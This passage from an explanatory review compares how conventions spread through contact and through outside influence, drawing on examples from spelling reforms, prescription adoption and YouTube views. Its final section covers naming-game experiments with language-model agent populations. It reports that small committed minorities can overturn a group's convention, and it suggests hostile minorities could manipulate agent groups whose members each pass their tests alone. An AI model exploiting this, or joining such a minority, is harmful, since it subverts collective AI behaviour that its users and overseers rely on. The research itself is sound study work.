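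A more serious problem is how the study measures opinions. Achitouv and colleagues inferred them from who retweeted whom, not from surveys or the content of messages. They used the retweets to place accounts on a map, with known campaigners on both sides as landmarks, and counted each account as belonging to the side where it landed. The same retweets also define each account's neighbours, so accounts that retweet each other will tend to land on the same side even if nobody has persuaded anybody.

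The circularity is easiest to see in a simpler method. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) models Catalan Twitter users by fixing the opinions of two opposed elites at −1 and +1 and repeatedly setting everyone else's opinion to the average of the accounts they retweet. A researcher who later compared these users with the accounts they retweet would find that each opinion matched the average almost exactly, because the method had set it to that average. The circularity in the climate study is less direct, and the study predicts next week's position rather than the present one. But successive three-week periods share two weeks of retweets, so much of next week's position is already in this week's data. This overlap also makes opinions look more persistent than they are.

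Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, checked the map by using a language model to classify users from their original tweets. The two methods agreed for 96 per cent of the 576 users whom both placed clearly on one side. This is good evidence that the map can tell committed opponents apart, but much weaker evidence that it can detect changes of mind. An error rate of 4 per cent is larger than the share of accounts that switch in a typical week, and the test excluded accounts near the border, which are the most likely to switch. Measurement error may also explain part of the finding that well-connected accounts rarely change sides, since their positions on the map are based on more retweets.

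The sample also changed, growing from 56,800 accounts in the first three months of the year to 114,000 in the summer. Of the 77,400 newcomers, 46,200 denied climate change, and they seldom changed sides. The average opinion moved from clearly accepting climate change to about even, largely because of who had joined. The field or the coupling could therefore differ between the two periods without anyone having become more or less easily influenced.

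The coupling in this study is best read as measuring how well an account's surroundings in the retweet network predict its position a week later. Its size is not comparable with that of Gautheron's J, because it applies to the average of the neighbours' opinions instead of their sum, and the formula lacks the factor of 2. To measure influence, researchers would need opinions from a source other than the retweets, just as Gautheron took preferences from solo papers instead of collaborations. Users' own tweets could provide those opinions if they write enough of them, though friends who read the same news would still change their minds together.

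## What the timing of adoption reveals

Historical records often leave out who knew whom. Old books, for instance, show how often writers used each spelling in a given year, but not which writers were in contact, so researchers can't make a network-based estimate like Gautheron's. They can still study how the share of the new spelling grew. A convention that spreads by contact starts slowly, because few people can pass it on, and speeds up as its users multiply. An order from an academy or a ministry has its full influence from the start, so the fastest change should come right after it.

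### The Bass equation

In 1969 Frank Bass put both kinds of spread into one equation. Let s be the share of people who have adopted the new convention. The share then grows at the rate

(a + b × s) × (1 − s)

The second factor is the share who have not yet adopted. Each of them adopts at a rate of a because of an outside source and b × s because of contact with adopters. (These two letters have nothing to do with the payoffs a and b in the earlier games.) If only the outside source matters and nobody has adopted at the start, the share after t years is

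s = 1 − e^(−at)

If only contact matters and the starting share is s₀, it is

s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀) / s₀) × e^(−bt))

which is a symmetrical S-curve. The table compares an outside source with a = 0.2 and contact with b = 0.5, starting from 1 per cent.

| Year | Outside source only | Contact only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% |
| 10 | 86% | 60% |
| 15 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 98% | nearly 100% |

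The two are easy to tell apart in the early years, but they would be hard to distinguish using records that began in year 15. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves* uses the same contrast to study bribery in pop radio.

The equation doesn't allow for people returning to the old convention. In it, even the first few adopters win some people over, whereas in Game 1 people who respond to the whole population stay with A until 40 per cent use B. The equation also leaves out expectations about what others will do, so Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967 would count entirely as an effect of the outside source.

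### The share due to an outside source

The values of a and b do not directly show which influence mattered more. Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, therefore estimate the share of all adoptions that the outside source caused. When a share s has adopted, the outside source accounts for a / (a + bs) of the adoptions happening at that moment. Averaging this from the first adopter to the last gives

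G = (a / b) × ln((a + b) / a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a and b are equal, G is ln 2, or 0.69, so the outside source causes more than two thirds of adoptions. It works at full strength throughout, while contact reaches full strength only when hardly anyone is left to convert. For the two to share the credit equally, b must be about 2.5 times a.

For the replacement of "spilt" by "spilled" in English, the estimates are a = 0.001 and b = 0.030 per year. That gives

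G = (0.001 / 0.030) × ln(31) = 0.11

so contact caused about 89 per cent of adoptions. The figure is rough, since an a that rounds to 0.001 could put G anywhere from 0.07 to 0.15. It also does not mean that 89 per cent would have adopted "spilled" without the outside source. In the model, the very first adopters have nobody to copy, and contact overtakes the outside source only once about 3 per cent have adopted. A source with a small share of the credit may still have been necessary to start the change.

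Ghanbarnejad and colleagues use "outside" for any influence that does not depend on how many people have already adopted, such as the convenience of a regular verb ending. A high G alone therefore does not show that an authority was at work.

### German spelling, Russian names and English verbs

Ghanbarnejad and colleagues applied the measure to yearly word counts from Google's collection of digitised books. These are some of their estimates:

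| Change | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| German words respelled in the 1901 reform | 0.218 | 0.000 |
| German words respelled with "ss" for "ß" in the 1996 reform | 0.229 | 0.000 |
| Russian names spelled with a final "v" | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| "Spilled" for "spilt" | 0.001 | 0.030 |

An outside source seems to have driven the spread of the German reforms almost entirely. At the 1996 rate, half of the remaining old spellings are replaced every three years, and three quarters within six. Yet six years after that reform, 77 per cent of Germans thought it was not sensible. Schools had to teach the new spelling, and opponents took their case to the Federal Constitutional Court. A convention can evidently take over in print while most people dislike it. But the counts are yearly, so if publishers had copied each other within a few months, the data would look the same as if they had each followed the reform.

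For Russian names, writers gradually replaced forms such as "Kolmogoroff" and "Kolmogorow" with "Kolmogorov". Contact dominated, which makes sense because the change began around 1900 and the first international agreement on spelling came only in 1950. The results for English verbs were mixed. Of the ten that had changed most, eight were becoming regular, mostly through contact. Outside influence dominated for "wake", the two influences were about equal for "smell", and the data for "cleave" were inconclusive.

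Ghanbarnejad and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated networks, where they could calculate the true outside share. In one simulation, each additional adopter among a person's contacts raised that person's chance of adopting. In the other, adopters had no effect on a person until they made up half of that person's contacts, which is closer to a coordination game.

| Simulation | True G | Estimate from fitting the Bass curve | Estimate from the speed of adoption at each share |
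|---|---|---|---|
| Each contact counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Threshold of one half | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

A cruder method, which only compares how well the two limiting curves fit, wrongly favoured the outside source in both simulations. The method based on speed did best in the simulations but poorly on the books. It relies on year-to-year differences, which magnify random noise, and yearly data push its estimates of G upwards. Fitting the Bass curve was less accurate in ideal conditions but gave steadier results on real data.

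### Norms with and without an authority

*The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) compares 2,541 changes in English and Spanish books from 1800 to 2008, sorted in advance by who had promoted them. The Royal Spanish Academy imposed 23 new spellings, such as "cuando" for "quando". Dictionaries and other informal authorities supported 900 American spellings, such as "center". The remaining changes had no authority behind them, or only one that accepted both forms.

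In their model, a fraction c of writers always use the same form. Among the others, a fraction γ follow the authority and the rest copy at random from existing text. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, shows how long it takes to halve the gap between a new form's current share and its final share.

| Change | Authority | γ | c | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Spanish spellings | Academy | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3 |
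| 900 American spellings | Informal | 0.02 | 0.003 | 30 |
| Spanish "sólo" for "solo" | None | 0.003 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Spanish past subjunctive in "-ra" rather than "-se" | None | almost 0 | 0.005 | 140 |
| 46 American words and phrases, such as "garbage" | None | almost 0 | 0.002 | 350 |

The Spanish academy's reforms took hold at almost exactly the same speed as the German ones. Finding this in two independent studies of different languages is good evidence that a formal authority produces a recognisable pattern of adoption.

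The evidence about informal authorities is weaker. "Sólo" spread as fast as the American spellings, so speed alone does not distinguish the two groups. Amato and colleagues also aligned the American spellings by the year each overtook its British rival, not by the date of any dictionary. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours", which is hard to explain if writers were following a dictionary.

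The near-zero values of γ do not prove that authorities were irrelevant either. For the changes without an authority, Amato and colleagues assumed that any institution pushed equally towards both forms, which cannot put one form far ahead of the other. Random copying preserves the existing mix on average, so only committed writers can drive the change in their model. But an authority that favoured "-ra" and had a γ of 0.005 would produce the same curve as 0.5 per cent of writers always using "-ra". They do have some separate evidence of commitment in this case, since people who prefer "-se" sometimes use "-ra" but people who prefer "-ra" seldom use "-se".

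Books are also an imperfect record of the spellings living writers choose. A Spanish volume from 1954 still contains "quando" because it reprints documents about a revolution in 1809. Amato and colleagues treat such reprints as the work of writers committed to the old form, although the editors presumably used "cuando" in their own writing.

### Activity that rises and falls together

A new spelling usually replaces the old one for good, but many activities rise and fall. Researchers who follow many places or people at once can try to separate the movements common to all the places or people from those specific to each one. Argollo de Menezes and Barabási (2004), in *Separating internal and external dynamics of complex systems*, do this with a simple calculation. They multiply each unit's usual share of all activity by the total at each moment. The result is the part of the unit's activity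 that it shares with the others, and the remainder is specific to that unit.

Suppose that a road carries 20 per cent of a region's traffic over three days:

| Day | Total traffic | Shared part | Actual traffic on the road | Road's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 160 | 140 | −20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 240 | 200 | −40 |

On the second day, the road carries 260 vehicles instead of the expected 200, so the road's own part is 60. To compare the two parts over time, Argollo de Menezes and Barabási divide the standard deviation of the shared part by that of the road's own part. Here the ratio is 33/43, or about 0.8, so the road's own fluctuations are slightly larger than the shared ones.

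The typical ratio of external to local fluctuations was about 0.08 for 374 internet routers and 462 components of a microchip, so most of their fluctuations were local. For 3,000 websites and 127 highways in Colorado, the ratio was about 1. The ratio can also depend on the time scale. *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008) cites a study of the New York Stock Exchange in which internal movements dominated on a scale of minutes and external ones on a scale of hours and days.

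The shared part, which Argollo de Menezes and Barabási call external, can also arise inside the system. The method defines the units' own parts so that they always add up to zero. If people in every town copied each other and a new word became more common everywhere at once, the method would count the whole rise as external. A broadcast that reached only one town would instead appear in that town's own part. The method also requires each unit's usual share to stay steady. That share changes when a convention takes over one town after another, so the method is better suited to daily traffic than to a lasting change of convention.

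### Sudden peaks and slow build-ups

A single burst of activity can also contain clues about its cause. After the Asian tsunami of 26 December 2004, internet searches for "tsunami" jumped and then slowly declined. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" built up before a film's release and fell at a similar pace afterwards. Crane and Sornette (2008) studied this difference in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, using eight months of viewing figures for nearly five million YouTube videos.

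About 90 per cent of the videos had little activity or only random ups and downs. For the other 500,000 or so, Crane and Sornette tested a model in which people respond to a prompt after widely varying delays, and each viewer may prompt others. If viewers rarely pass a video on, views should fall quickly after a sudden peak. If each viewer brings in almost one more on average, the decline should be slower, and slower still if word of mouth produced the peak.

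| Before the peak | Passing on | Views t days after the peak | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Little | Proportional to 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Sudden jump | Strong | Proportional to 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Gradual build-up | Strong | Proportional to 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

The model predicts exponents of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, and a single value of θ, 0.4, matches all three. Crane and Sornette also grouped videos by how slowly views fell and found that those with the slowest decline had built up most beforehand. This is fairly strong support because the model could have failed the test. The middle row is especially useful because it describes an outside event that sets off spread by contact.

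A gradual build-up still does not prove that interest spread by word of mouth. The Harry Potter film had a known release date and plenty of advertising, so searches could have grown without anyone mentioning it to a friend. People can also watch a video without having to match what others do, so a burst of views can at best model how people first hear of a new convention, not whether they keep to it.

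### S-curves without contact

Differences between people can produce an S-curve even if nobody influences anyone else. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, give the example of a product whose price falls steadily. Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year, and the highest price each person will pay follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The share who have bought the product is 2 per cent after two years, 9 after three, 25 after four, 50 after five, 75 after six and 91 after seven. A Bass curve fitted to these figures would attribute nearly all the purchases to contact between people, although each buyer responded only to the price.

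The steadily falling price matters here because different personal thresholds can look like contagion when outside pressure grows. If people merely responded at different speeds to an outside source of constant strength, the quickest would adopt first and adoption would slow from the start. Conventions often change under growing outside pressure, for example when each new class of students learns from a new textbook.

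Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, conclude that a typical adoption curve may fit either social learning or differences in people's thresholds. The typical spread across space is also consistent with both, so spatial data do not resolve the ambiguity. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows, however, that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave a characteristic "footprint" on the curve, even when people differ. Using these footprints requires good data on the curve's exact shape, and an outside pressure that changes over time can alter that shape.

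The slow start may also come from how people use language. Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, studied 408 French expressions that had gained new meanings and found at least one S-shaped rise in frequency in 295 of them. In most cases, the rise followed a long period of rare but steady use, which sometimes lasted centuries. Their model reproduces both phases without a network or an authority. It has one representative speaker, who chooses between two expressions according to remembered uses.

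### Did doctors copy their colleagues?

The best-known dispute over timing concerns the antibiotic tetracycline, which went on sale in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel used prescription records to find out when 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities first prescribed it, and asked doctors whom they turned to for advice or discussion. *Medical Innovation* (1966), their book on the study, made tetracycline a classic example of an innovation spreading through a social network.

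Van den Bulte and Lilien pointed out that the manufacturer, Lederle, was advertising heavily at the same time. Its budget allowed for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, and its sales representatives visited doctors in person. Asked what had first influenced them, 57 per cent of doctors named sales representatives and 7 per cent named colleagues. However, colleagues were the most common final source of information before adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for sales representatives.

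Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed 17 months of data on 121 of the doctors, using four measures of exposure to colleagues who had already adopted. When the analysis left out advertising, all four had a statistically significant effect. The odds of adopting in a given month were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure as for one with none. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving less weight to older advertisements. None of the four effects remained significant, while Lederle's advertising was associated with adoption in every version of the analysis.

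This shows that the original data are poor evidence of contagion, but not that doctors ignored their colleagues. The advertising figure was the same for all doctors each month and rose along with the number of adopters. Its estimated effect could therefore include the effect of anything else that grew over those months, including contagion that affected all the doctors alike. The analysis found no clear difference, within the same month, between doctors whose contacts had adopted and doctors whose contacts had not. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that they may have missed subtle contagion, for instance if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then helped persuade them.

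Doctors also had little reason to consult each other about tetracycline. It resembled drugs they already used, and they could see within days whether it worked. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied a riskier decision, whether to prescribe a new drug for a chronic and potentially fatal viral infection when its long-term benefits were uncertain. They controlled for sales calls to individual doctors and for any changes over time that affected all doctors alike. They still found contagion between connected doctors, and it was stronger when the colleague who had already adopted the drug prescribed it often. But doctors who refer patients to each other may also treat similar patients, and controlling for changes over time does not remove that similarity.

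## Conventions among language models

Doctors who refer patients to each other may be alike in ways nobody recorded, but copies of a language model are identical. A language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and all its copies share that training. This training is an extreme global influence, as if everyone in a population had read the same textbook and nothing else. That makes groups of copies a hard test of whether researchers can tell local influence from global influence. But researchers can also decide which copies meet, record every exchange and run the same history again, which they can't do with doctors or physicists.

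### Twenty-four copies and two letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. A group usually had 24 agents, each a copy of the same model with its own record of play. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Before choosing, an agent received the rules, the letters in a newly shuffled order and details of its last five interactions. The instructions described a two-player game without mentioning a group or a change of partners, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

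The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When agents could choose from ten letters, groups of every model settled on a single letter, all but Llama 2 by the fifteenth round. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups settled on "A", which individual agents already chose far more often than any other letter. The more revealing test offered only Q and M, which agents with no record of play chose about equally often.

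| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Chance that two groups settled on the same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 82% |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 53% |

The last column, calculated from the one before it, helps to separate the two influences. Two agents with no record of play would match about half the time. Two agents from the same settled group always match, so something during play produced the agreement. But two Llama 3 agents from different groups, who have never met, also match. If accidents within each group had decided the winner, they would match only half the time. The Claude groups come close to that. They split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

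Flint Ashery and colleagues call the tendency of whole groups to favour one letter a collective bias. In Llama 3.1, they traced it to agents' early choices. After one match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A difference between the letters first appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45 per cent of cases, though the two rates would have been equal if the model treated the letters alike. Overall, M's share rose to 56 per cent at the third choice, and its early successes then made it more common still.

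Agents showed no overall preference in their first two choices, but they tended to favour M once they had longer records of their interactions. Every copy of the model shared this tendency, so it was a global influence, even though it appeared only after agents had interacted. A researcher who looked only at first choices would miss it and might wrongly attribute the winning convention entirely to contact between agents.

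The same preference affects how easily a committed minority can overturn a settled letter. These are the smallest minorities that succeeded:

| Model | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

For comparison, the earlier method for calculating critical masses gives about 17 per cent if agents choose the letter that most of their last five partners chose. In Llama 3 groups, one committed agent among 48 was enough to replace Q, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures come from larger groups with a memory of only three interactions, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. These results suggest that small hostile minorities could manipulate some groups of agents, even if each agent passes its tests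 when tested alone.

### Had the models already read the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arose spontaneously. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. The models' training text probably includes research on coordination games.
2. A model that receives the instructions can identify the situation as a coordination game.
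3. It can state that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice.
4. Many models can also predict that the players will converge on one choice.
5. A group that agrees may therefore only be reproducing published results, and its behaviour would look the same either way.

To support the second, third and fourth steps, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game was, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models answered the first two questions correctly, and somewhat fewer answered the third correctly. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that nonsense names would help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They would be more convinced by a completely new game or by an experiment with strict control over the training text.

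They also object that, after a success, the program's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matching one, so the agent trivially repeats that name.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such a rule explains why a pair keeps its name, but not how pairs with different names come to agree. Later simulations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) support them. Agents in these simulations can choose either of two words at every turn, regardless of what has happened before, and nearly all groups still agree.

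The reply to the main argument has three parts. First, when the researchers asked whether the opponent was one player or a population, every model always answered one player. The models are therefore predicting convergence between two partners, and the group would stay divided if each pair permanently kept its first matching name. Second, all names earn the same payoff, so recognising the game does not tell an agent which name will win. Third, agents that simply stuck to an established choice would not switch to a committed minority's name, and Llama 3.1 groups would not have abandoned Q on their own.

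The first part is convincing, and the figures for early choices strengthen it. If every agent repeated its letter after a match and took its partner's letter after a mismatch, an M-player and a Q-player who met would swap letters, and the number of M-players would never change. Agreement must therefore come from how agents respond to longer records, which the models' textbook answers do not describe.

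However, none of this refutes the first three steps of the objection. The models may well have learned how to play such games from published research. People also bring prior knowledge to these games, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite a finding that economics students reach equilibrium more often in coordination games. But a player who knows that matching is good still has to find out what others are playing. The objection therefore weakens the claim that models invented coordination themselves much more than the claim that a group's agreement arose through interaction.

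The reply's other evidence is weaker on which name wins. Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q, which counts against a learned rule of keeping whatever is established, but a strong built-in preference for M would have the same effect. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that collective bias differs from model to model. This makes a single script shared by all models unlikely, but the same differences would be expected if each model's own training favoured a particular name.

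### Taking the interaction away

A more direct test is to remove the records through which agents can influence each other. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, did this with groups of ten agents and ten nonsense labels, shuffling the labels before every choice. They tested TinyLlama, Yi-1.5 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Without records of earlier play, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. With records of three or ten interactions, all 90 runs reached full agreement at least once, though some groups later lost it. Agreement therefore depended on the history of play, but removing the records also hides an agent's own past choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its partners.

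Another experiment found agreement that interaction can hardly explain. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) showed every agent in groups of 24 the same ten names in the same order. With five of his twelve models, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty interactions. The average agent had by then played fewer than two rounds. These groups established a convention by interaction 50, the earliest point at which his rule could detect one. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, groups of these models needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name.

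The models agreed instantly because they saw the names in the same order, but a shared preference for the name itself seems to have decided which one won. The tendency to agree did not reverse even when Bin Tareaf rewarded mismatches, so some of it had little to do with the incentive to coordinate. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their results.

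### When the winner is no longer an accident

If chance events early in a game decide which word wins, repeated runs should produce different winners. Flint and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of words from a test of stereotypes. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 possible records. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every record, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups.

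In small groups, early luck could make either word win. In larger groups, luck averaged out and the models' shared responses decided the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, "African" won 63 per cent of runs at first and 100 per cent as the group grew. Above a certain size, the same word won every run that reached agreement. That size was two agents for one pair of words and about 10,000 for another. The winner also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups chose "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", although agents' first choices were nearly the same in all four models.

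A winner this certain scores 0 on O'Connor's scale of conventionality. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) similarly requires of norms that groups in similar conditions can settle on different outcomes. Large groups with a fixed winner do not meet this requirement. Lewis requires only that people would have kept to the alternative if they had been following it. By that standard, M can count as a convention in Llama 3 groups, because groups that start on Q stay there, even though none of the 40 groups reached Q on its own. M cannot count as a convention in Llama 3.1 groups, because they abandon Q.

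### The same training on different networks

Which convention wins can depend on the network as well as the model's training. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the response probabilities from the previous study to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In some populations, any two agents could interact. In others, each agent had four fixed partners chosen at random, or the number of partners varied from agent to agent.

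GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 agents agreed fastest when any agent could meet any other and slowest when each had four partners, which took up to twelve times as long. Llama showed no consistent order. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network.

Both exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had four partners, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The winner also switched between "tall" and "short". Every agent had the same response probabilities, so the pattern of contact must have reversed the result. The reversal became more reliable as the population grew, so it was not due to chance, and training and the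 network together determined the winner.

In the two remaining combinations, Llama with "young" and "old" and Llama with "more" and "less", agents never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed partners, they reached agreement in every run with "young" and "old", but with "more" and "less" they did so in only a tenth of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger populations. When the researchers kept four partners per agent but reshuffled them before each interaction, agents never reached agreement with either pair. Lasting contact between the same agents therefore made agreement possible for "young" and "old", whereas fixed neighbours had kept people divided in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment.

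### How similar are these groups to people?

Agreement on a name does not show that models reach or abandon conventions in the same way as people. In the human experiment behind the 25 per cent figure, conventions tipped when committed minorities made up between 21 and 25 per cent of a group. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven of his twelve models, and none of the estimates fell in that range. Two models tipped at 20 per cent, which in a group of 24 differs from 21 per cent by less than one agent. The other five differed more clearly, needing at least 30 per cent. Of the remaining five models, two kept their convention against every minority he tested, two formed no convention to overturn, and one was not given this test.

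His models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, in versions small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models. But they show that researchers should not use an untested model to estimate how large a minority would have to be to change a convention among people.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

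The Ising model's coupling and field are easier to estimate when researchers can choose what each agent sees. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents what everyone else in their group currently thought and asked which of two opinions they supported. Nothing rewarded agreement, so this measures conformity, not coordination. Let m be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first was close to the Ising formula for a single person's choice, in the form

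1 / (1 + exp(−2β(m + h)))

β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its built-in preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 8 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of the group holds the second. A large group that starts with that majority will stay with the second opinion, even though its members would favour the first on their own.

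This method separates following others from a built-in preference at a single moment. To separate them over a whole game, researchers could train two versions of one model that differ only in which of two nonsense names they favour. They would then form groups made up entirely of the first version, entirely of the second, or half of each. Some groups would play normally. In others, each agent would receive records from a different earlier game, so it would have a history to respond to but could not influence anyone in its group.

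If agents agreed in normal play but not with borrowed records, the agreement would have arisen through interaction. If the winning name changed with the version of the model, the winner would have depended on training. Comparing how often agents match within a group and between groups, as in the table for Q and M, would show how much was left to chance. Each agent would need its own order of names, and the experiment should cover several settings for how randomly a model picks its answers. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that more randomness can greatly speed up or slow down agreement, depending on the model.

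The proposed experiment would also have to pair agents randomly. In Saab and Abdallah's groups of four different models, agents with records reached agreement in only 21 of 126 runs when the program paired those with similar preferences. When it spread the same number of conversations randomly across the group, they reached agreement in 78. Some mixed groups stayed divided even though the different models met often, while groups of each model alone could agree. If the experiment's half-and-half groups did the same, contact would have been too weak to overcome the difference in training.

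To answer Barrie and Törnberg as well, the researchers would have to train the original model from scratch on text with nothing about coordination games. A small model might be enough, since even TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached agreement when it had records of past play.
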